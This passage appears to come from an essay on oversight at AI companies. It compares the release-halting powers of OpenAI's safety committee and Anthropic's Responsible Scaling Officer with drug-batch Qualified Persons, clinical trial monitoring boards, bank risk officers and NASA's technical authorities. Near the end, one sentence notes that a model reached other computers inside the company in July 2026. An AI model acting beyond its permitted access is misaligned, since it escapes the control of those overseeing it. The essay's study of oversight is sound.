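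Like the board of 2023, a safety committee depends on others to carry out its decisions. If it ordered a halt and the executives, engineers and largest investor all wanted the launch, it would have legal authority but little other support. It would also need reasons it could state. The directors in 2023 never gave staff a persuasive explanation, and the SSC might have the same difficulty in a public dispute, since its chair treats its proceedings as confidential. A failed test is easier to explain than a loss of trust, but only if the committee is willing to discuss it.

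Most of the directors who lost in 2023 also lost their seats. Any committee member or Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) considering a confrontation with a chief executive knows that, and may accept less than they want.

That week differed from a halted release in other ways. Dismissing Altman threatened the company's survival, and so the jobs and shares of everyone who signed the letter. Employees are unlikely to threaten to resign over a three-week delay to a model. A halt can also end without embarrassing anyone once the company has fixed the problem, whereas there was no compromise between removing Altman and reinstating him. Staff may even side with the reviewer, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra, when OpenAI's researchers reportedly raised the concerns that kept it from release.

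A decision to halt a release is easier to weaken than the decision to fire Altman, whose supporters had to defeat the board in public. A chief executive who dislikes a halt could ask for a shorter one, release the model to a few customers, or take the matter to the full board, which sits above both the SSC and the RSO. Outsiders might never hear of it. Kolter's testimony that the SSC met no pushback suggests that this has not happened at OpenAI yet.

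The events of November 2023 are therefore weak evidence that an ordinary halt would fail. They are stronger evidence that an open-ended halt on a flagship model would fail while competitors kept releasing theirs, because investors and staff would have as much to lose as they did in 2023.

### What the companies have changed

| Cause | Cases | What has changed since |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer did not know | GPT-4 test in India; ChatGPT | The SSC's chair may attend all meetings of the for-profit's board |
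| The company claimed an exemption or read the rule narrowly | The reported GPT-4 Turbo dispute; GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI has promised to revise its framework, but had apparently not done so by early November 2026 |
| Time ran short | GPT-4o; Anthropic's late tests | OpenAI delayed its open-weight model in 2025 for more testing; Anthropic dropped the three-month deadline |
| Someone overruled the reviewer | Bing in 2023; the dismissal of Altman | California and Delaware can enforce the SSC's power to halt a release |

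Companies have made the least progress on narrow readings of their own policies. The wording that OpenAI called ambiguous in February apparently still applied nine months later, so the company could make the same argument about its next High model. Anthropic has reduced the problem by loosening its policy, but that also leaves fewer rules to enforce.

Employees can now speak more freely. Until 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to sign a promise not to criticise it or risk losing their vested shares. Kokotajlo refused, and was prepared to give up about $1.7 million. OpenAI then said it would drop the clause and release former employees from it. Almost everything known about the Indian test comes from people who had left the company, so dropping the clause may help expose the next case as much as any change to the committee would.

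Both companies' rules could still fail to prevent another test like the one in India, since Microsoft's framework may provide little scrutiny of OpenAI's models and the SSC doesn't oversee Microsoft. The committee would have its best chance to stop such a test before OpenAI handed over the model, so it would need to review models before partners receive them, not only before public release.

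## What medicine, banking and spaceflight show about people with the power to say no

Anthropic created its RSO role in 2023 and OpenAI its committee in 2024, so neither has much of a record. Other industries have dealt for decades with the same problem, which is that the people who want to go ahead usually know more, and have more to gain, than the people who are supposed to check them.

The European Union gives a named person the final signature on each batch of a medicine. Clinical trials rely on committees that can only advise but see results the drug company can't. Large American banks must employ a chief risk officer who reports to the board as well as to the chief executive. NASA gave its engineers and safety staff their own authority after it lost a second space shuttle.

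### The person who signs for each batch of medicine

In the EU, nobody may sell a batch of medicine until a Qualified Person (QP), who must have the scientific training and experience that the law specifies, has certified it. Under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), the QP certifies in a register that the manufacturer made and checked the batch as the law and the medicine's marketing authorisation (the regulator's licence to sell it) require. The register must remain available to inspectors for at least five years.

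Certification by a Qualified Person (QP) is a sign-off in the strict sense, because the batch waits if the QP is ill or undecided. Under *Annex 16* (2015), the European Commission's detailed guidance on batch release, an uncertified batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. Labels, separate storage or computer controls keep it out of the saleable stock. The European Union requires every manufacturer to have at least one QP "permanently and continuously" available so that somebody can sign.

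Annex 16 lists 21 points that the QP must make sure are covered, such as supplier audits, complete records and test results for the finished product, but trained staff or outside firms can do the work. The QP therefore relies on the factory's quality system when signing, and needs continuing assurance that it is reliable.

A Qualified Person (QP) has little room for interpretation. If something unexpected happens during manufacture, the QP may still certify the batch, but only if the ingredients, packaging and finished medicine meet their registered specifications. Staff must also investigate the cause and conclude that the effect on quality, safety and efficacy is negligible. A QP who thinks a specification is badly written cannot certify the batch against a better one instead. OpenAI had much more freedom in February 2026, when it called its own framework's wording "ambiguous" and released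 GPT-5.3-Codex under a narrower reading.

On paper, QPs are not very independent. Most draw a salary from the manufacturer, and a manufacturer with the right qualifications may even act as their own QP. The directive therefore holds QPs responsible whatever their relationship with the manufacturer. National authorities can discipline or suspend a QP who neglects the job, so a manager who presses a QP to sign is asking them to risk their career. By contrast, nobody outside Anthropic licenses its RSO or could suspend them.

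American rules give similar authority to a team. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, every drug manufacturer must have a unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, packaging, labels and finished drugs. The unit also approves or rejects procedures and specifications that affect a drug's quality. A team can keep working when one member resigns, though it may be harder to tell afterwards who refused.

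The American unit's authority also covers drugs that another company makes or stores under contract. OpenAI's committee has no comparable authority over Microsoft.

Refusing is also easier in medicine because each decision is small. When a batch is rejected, the manufacturer loses only that batch, and the next may be fine. Blocking the release of a flagship AI model could cost the company months of revenue, and everyone there would know who had blocked it.

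### The trial committee that can only advise

In many clinical trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is getting the new drug. Someone still has to watch the results as they come in, in case the drug is killing people. In 1967 an advisory group to the US National Institutes of Health proposed formal committees to do this, arguing that people who design and run a trial may not judge its early results objectively. These committees are now called data monitoring committees, or data and safety monitoring boards.

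Data monitoring committees in clinical trials are weak by most of the tests that apply to AI bodies. The FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) describes a committee that "advises the sponsor", the company or institution responsible for the trial. The sponsor usually appoints the members, often chooses the chair, and may draft the charter. A committee can have as few as three members. US rules require one only for some emergency research on patients who cannot give consent. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) is meant to replace the 2006 guidance, but it was still a draft in July 2026.

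If a clinical trial's committee says nothing, the trial continues. *Essential statistical principles of clinical trials of pain treatments*, a guide to trial design, describes the committee's role as "purely advisory".

The committee's access to information makes up for this. As a rule, only the committee and the statisticians who prepare its reports see the results for each treatment group while the trial is running. The FDA wants sponsors kept from seeing these results because a sponsor who knew which group was doing better might run the rest of the trial differently. The reports often have two parts, and the sponsor can read the open part, on matters such as recruitment, but not the closed part, which compares the groups.

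Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib shows how much this can matter. The drug raised "good" cholesterol, and Pfizer hoped it would prevent heart attacks and strokes. The trial, called ILLUMINATE, enrolled 15,067 people at high risk of heart disease. 7,533 took torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, and 7,534 took atorvastatin with a placebo, according to the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010). The plan was to follow them for an average of four and a half years.

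The monitoring board reviewed major events every month (Pink Sheet, *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program*, 2006). About a month before the trial ended, the board told Pfizer that there was no reason to stop (Medical Xpress, *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs*, 2007). Days before the trial ended, a Pfizer executive told investors that the company was preparing to apply for approval (Patient Care Online, *Mortality in Phase III Trial Pulls Plug on HDL-Booster*).

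On 1 December 2006 the board found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer (2006) announced on 2 December that it had learned of the recommendation that day, though Patient Care Online reports that it heard late the previous evening. By either account, Pfizer ended the trial, every other torcetrapib trial and the drug's development within about a day. Patients had been in the trial for a median of 550 days, and under the original plan they would have stayed in it for roughly three more years.

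Pfizer could hardly have spotted the danger from the combined total of 133 deaths among 15,067 people already at high risk, which was under 1 percent. The danger showed only in the split between groups, with 82 deaths (1.1 percent) among people taking torcetrapib and 51 (0.7 percent) among the rest. If the drug had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would come up by chance less than once in a hundred trials. A board that checks the comparison every month is more likely to be misled by chance, so trials normally settle their statistical rules before anyone sees it. The investigators' final analysis put the risk of death 58 percent higher with torcetrapib.

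Pfizer had no formal duty to follow the monitoring committee's recommendation, and stopping the trial meant giving up a potential billion-dollar product. But if it had continued, it would have had to justify that decision to the FDA and to the doctors treating the patients. According to the FDA's guidance, the ethics committee at each trial site may also act independently on such a recommendation, so a sponsor that ignored the advice could lose its trial sites one by one. The case doesn't show how often sponsors resist less dramatic advice, which rarely becomes public.

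In some trials, a sponsor that rejects the monitoring board's advice must explain why. *The impact of high versus standard enteral protein provision on functional recovery*, the protocol for a trial of protein feeding after admission to intensive care, gives the sponsor the final decision. If the sponsor rejects the board's advice, it must send that advice and its reasons to the ethics committee that reviews the trial.

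An AI company could copy this with little effort. OpenAI could promise to send California's attorney general any request from its committee that executives turn down, along with their reasons. The memorandum OpenAI signed in 2025 does not require this.

The secrecy is harder to copy in AI development. A sponsor could spoil a trial by knowing too much, but an AI developer needs to see a model's failures to fix them. The nearest equivalent would be a final set of tests that the developers never see, so that they cannot train the model to pass them. The committee would get the results first.

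Another FDA idea fits AI better. Some trials finish too quickly for a committee to be of much use, so the agency suggests planned pauses for the committee to review the data before the next group of patients enrols. An AI company could release a model to a few customers and, by default, hold each wider release until its committee had reviewed what happened in the previous stage. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview had stages like these, but the company has not described an independent review between them.

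### The risk officer with two bosses

A bank's chief risk officer (CRO) oversees how much risk the bank takes on. After the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, the Federal Reserve's Regulation YY made the post compulsory at large banks. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Risk-management and risk committee requirements* (2023), the CRO reports directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The bank must also set the CRO's pay so that it encourages an objective assessment of risk. These rules apply to bank holding companies with at least $100 billion in assets, according to the Code's *Applicability*, and similar rules apply to those with $50 billion to $100 billion.

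Anthropic's policy doesn't settle either matter for the RSO. If the RSO reports only to Dario Amodei, a disagreement with him might never reach the directors. A CRO in the same position would still have a regular reason to talk to directors, because the committee must receive the CRO's reports at least every quarter and the CRO must tell it about emerging risks.

The CRO's formal power is more limited than the RSO's. Regulation YY has the CRO oversee bank-wide risk limits and monitor whether staff comply with them, but it doesn't expressly give the CRO power to block a transaction. If the bank enforces a limit, it can still stop a transaction because a trader has to ask permission to exceed it, but trades within the limit don't need the CRO's approval.

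The bank's risk committee somewhat resembles OpenAI's. The bank's committee must deal only with risk management, meet at least quarterly, and keep full records, including records of its decisions. Its chair must not have worked for the bank in the previous three years or be a close relative of a recent executive officer. The section sets no such test for the other members, and California's memorandum with OpenAI likewise protects the independence of the committee's chair but not of everyone else.

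*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compared US banks whose chief risk officer (CRO) reported directly to the board with banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive or someone else. It measured performance by shareholders' returns and by return on equity, which is profit relative to the money shareholders have invested. Banks whose CRO reported to the board lost significantly less. More familiar features of good governance, such as an independent board, mostly made no difference or went with worse results.

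In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Ellul and Yerramilli examined more than 70 of the largest US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was, using measures such as the chief risk officer's seniority, the officer's pay relative to the chief executive's, and the experience of the board's risk committee. Banks that scored higher before the financial crisis had less exposure to extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was also associated with a lower risk of extreme losses the next.

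Both studies are observational, because no one assigned reporting lines to banks at random. A cautious chief executive may appoint a powerful CRO and also avoid risky mortgages. The bank would then have survived with a weak CRO too. Ellul and Yerramilli's statistical methods account for lasting differences between banks, but a change in a bank's attitude could still affect both its risk controls and its lending.

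Some evidence suggests that lasting differences between banks matter. In *This Time Is the Same*, Fahlenbrach, Prilmeier and Stulz (2012) found that banks that did badly in the 1998 financial crisis also did badly in 2007 and 2008. They attribute this to unchanged business models, such as heavy borrowing and reliance on short-term funding. So a direct line from the chief risk officer to the board may partly reflect a different kind of bank.

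*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) followed 157 large US banks from 1995 to 2010 and found that those that appointed a chief risk officer went on to hold more of the new, complex derivatives that regulators worried about. One of the paper's explanations is that trading managers became less careful once somebody else was in charge of risk.

Both findings can be true, because the studies measured different things and a company can have a chief risk officer who has little power. For AI companies, the more worrying possibility is that a safety officer with little power makes everyone else less careful. The evidence for giving such an officer direct access to the board is better, though modest.

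Even a post required by law can go unfilled. Silicon Valley Bank had no permanent chief risk officer for most of the last eight months of 2022, and it failed in March 2023. It failed mainly because its long-dated investments lost value when interest rates rose and depositors withdrew their money very quickly, but it had spent much of 2022 without the one executive whose job was to press the board about such risks. Anthropic's promise to keep its Responsible Scaling Officer post filled is sensible. European drug law goes further by barring a manufacturer without a Qualified Person from releasing any batch for sale.

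### NASA's engineers

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold, and they feared the rubber rings sealing the boosters' joints would not work. No shuttle had flown with its seals colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit. NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to discuss it privately. During the break, a senior executive told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then approved the launch. A joint failed, and all seven crew members died.

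Thiokol's engineers at first persuaded the company to withhold its sign-off on the launch. The sign-off failed as a safeguard because the man who gave it worked for people who wanted to keep their customer happy. The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident also found that the officials who made the final decision did not know the engineers still objected.

Seventeen years later, a piece of insulating foam hit Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers asked for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) wrote that engineers had to prove that the situation was unsafe, when the usual rule is to prove that it is safe.

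The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every waiver of them. NASA's headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, then replaced it in 2006 with a system that runs largely through the directors of its field centres. It now has separate authorities for engineering, safety, and health and medical matters.

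Under NASA's rules, a project manager who wants to accept a remaining safety risk needs the formal agreement of the relevant authority. If people's lives are at stake, those who will take the risk must also consent. An authority that refuses can take the dispute up through the agency, as far as the Administrator, who heads it. The manager may sometimes continue the work in the meantime, but must tell the next level up.

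In June 2006, before the second shuttle flight after Columbia, NASA's chief engineer and its chief of safety both formally opposed the launch because they worried about foam coming off another part of the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two men did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery launched on 4 July and returned safely.

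The flight's success does not establish whether Griffin judged the risk correctly. But people could examine his override, because the public knew before the launch that two named officials had refused and that he had overruled them. By contrast, a dispute between Amodei and the RSO could end without any outsider learning of it.

### The eight questions applied

| Question | Qualified Person | Data monitoring committee | Bank CRO | NASA technical authorities |
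|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Sign-off | Recommendation | Oversees limits and reports | Must agree to a safety risk, but others can overrule them |
| Scope | Every batch before sale | The trial or trials it monitors | The whole bank | Technical requirements and safety risks |
| If it does nothing | The batch waits | The trial continues | Business continues | Formal agreement is missing |
| Who can overrule it | Nobody in the company, though it can replace the QP | The sponsor | The chief executive or the board | More senior officials, up to the Administrator |
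| Who appoints it | The manufacturer | Usually the sponsor | The bank | NASA, outside the project's management |
| Financial interest | Usually a salary from the manufacturer | FDA advises against serious conflicts | Salary, under rules meant to keep it objective | Government salary and separate funding |
| Access to information | Batch records and test results | Results hidden from the sponsor | Monitoring across the bank | Technical data and project reviews |
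| Record of use | A register that inspectors can read | Public when a trial stops early | Committee records, mostly private | Formal dissents, some of them public |

None of the four has every advantage. The QP has the strongest authority but draws a salary from the company. The monitoring committee has little authority, but its members are outsiders who see results hidden from the sponsor. OpenAI's committee looks most like the monitoring committee, though it has no such hidden results, and the attorneys general's agreements give it a stronger power on paper. Anthropic's RSO looks most like the QP but has no inspector.

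### Proposals to borrow from these industries

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has argued in several papers that AI companies should copy established risk management methods. In *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks From AI* (2023), he adapts a model common in banking. The teams that build and sell products manage the risks they create. Specialists, such as a chief risk officer's staff, advise and challenge them. Internal auditors check that both groups are doing their jobs and report to the board. Europe's code of practice for AI describes much the same division of work.

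The lapse in Anthropic's bioweapon filters shows what three layers of checks could add. The engineers responsible for the contractors' system should have turned the filters on. A risk team could have asked for proof that the filters covered every way of reaching the model, and an auditor could have found the gap by sampling some conversations. Each check would have been fairly simple and needed no new science.

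In *AGI Labs Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Schuett thinks internal auditors could find weak practices, give directors a more accurate view of the risks, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He concedes that auditing slows a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on how good the auditors are. Auditors have no power to stop a release, so at best an audit would help someone with that power use it well.

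*How to Design an AI Ethics Board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) treats whether the board's decisions should be binding as a design choice, along with its membership, legal form and resources. The Challenger disaster seems to favor binding decisions. The ILLUMINATE trial suggests that non-binding advice can also work if the board has its own information and the company would have to answer to someone else for ignoring the advice.

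Other specialists seem receptive to these ideas. For *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance*, Schuett, Dreksler, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) asked experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 proposals, including appointing a chief risk officer and setting up a board risk committee. On average, the 51 who replied agreed with every proposal. This is evidence that the proposals are not eccentric, but the respondents were judging arrangements that few AI companies had tried.

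Silicon Valley Bank failed despite having a risk committee, internal auditors and a regulator, which is the natural objection to copying banks. Schuett's proposals would be more convincing if researchers could show which parts of banks' risk governance prevented losses, but the studies of chief risk officers don't separate the parts well. His argument is still reasonable for companies that have none of these safeguards, because the methods are cheap compared with training a model and other firms already know how to run them.

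### Where the comparison fails

The QP checks whether a batch matches a medicine that regulators have already judged to be safe enough. Nobody has made that judgement about a new frontier model, so the RSO has to help decide both what counts as safe enough and whether the model meets that standard, using a policy that the RSO can propose to change. The closest equivalent in medicine is the original decision to license the drug, which in Europe is made by regulators rather than by an employee of the manufacturer.

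The case for copying the QP is therefore strongest on questions of fact. An officer could certify that staff had run every required test on the final version of a model and that the safeguards were working for every group of users, and it would be reasonable to give that officer an absolute veto. A veto based on whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks is harder to defend by analogy, because the officer would have no specification to cite and the chief executive could claim to be just as good a judge.

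Companies could write more specifications. If OpenAI had promised beforehand to hold back any model that refused fewer than 90 percent of disallowed cyberattack requests, someone could have certified that GPT-6 Astra passed, because it refused 91.5 percent. But OpenAI would have chosen both the threshold and the test, while a drug company has to persuade a regulator to accept both.

The regulator also protects the person who refuses. A drugmaker's Qualified Person who won't sign can tell a manager that inspectors will read the register, and a bank's chief risk officer can point to the Federal Reserve. Frontier developers have faced partly similar oversight only since 2026. The European Commission can demand records and ask a developer to withdraw a model, and California can punish a company for breaking its own framework. Neither licenses the officer who can refuse a release or approves models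 before release.

Competition matters too. Every company that sells medicines in Europe needs a QP, so a careful manufacturer doesn't lose its market to one that skips the signature. An RSO who delays a model has no assurance that competitors face the same check. NASA had political deadlines in 1986, but no rival was about to offer its customers another shuttle.

A medicine does nothing while it sits in a warehouse, so checking it just before sale is early enough. An AI model can write code, use tools and reach other computers before any customer sees it, as OpenAI found in July 2026, so a quarantine for AI would have to begin inside the company. Anthropic's 24-hour review before wider internal use is a small step in that direction, but it would work like a drug factory's quarantine only if employees could not run the model until the reviewer had signed.
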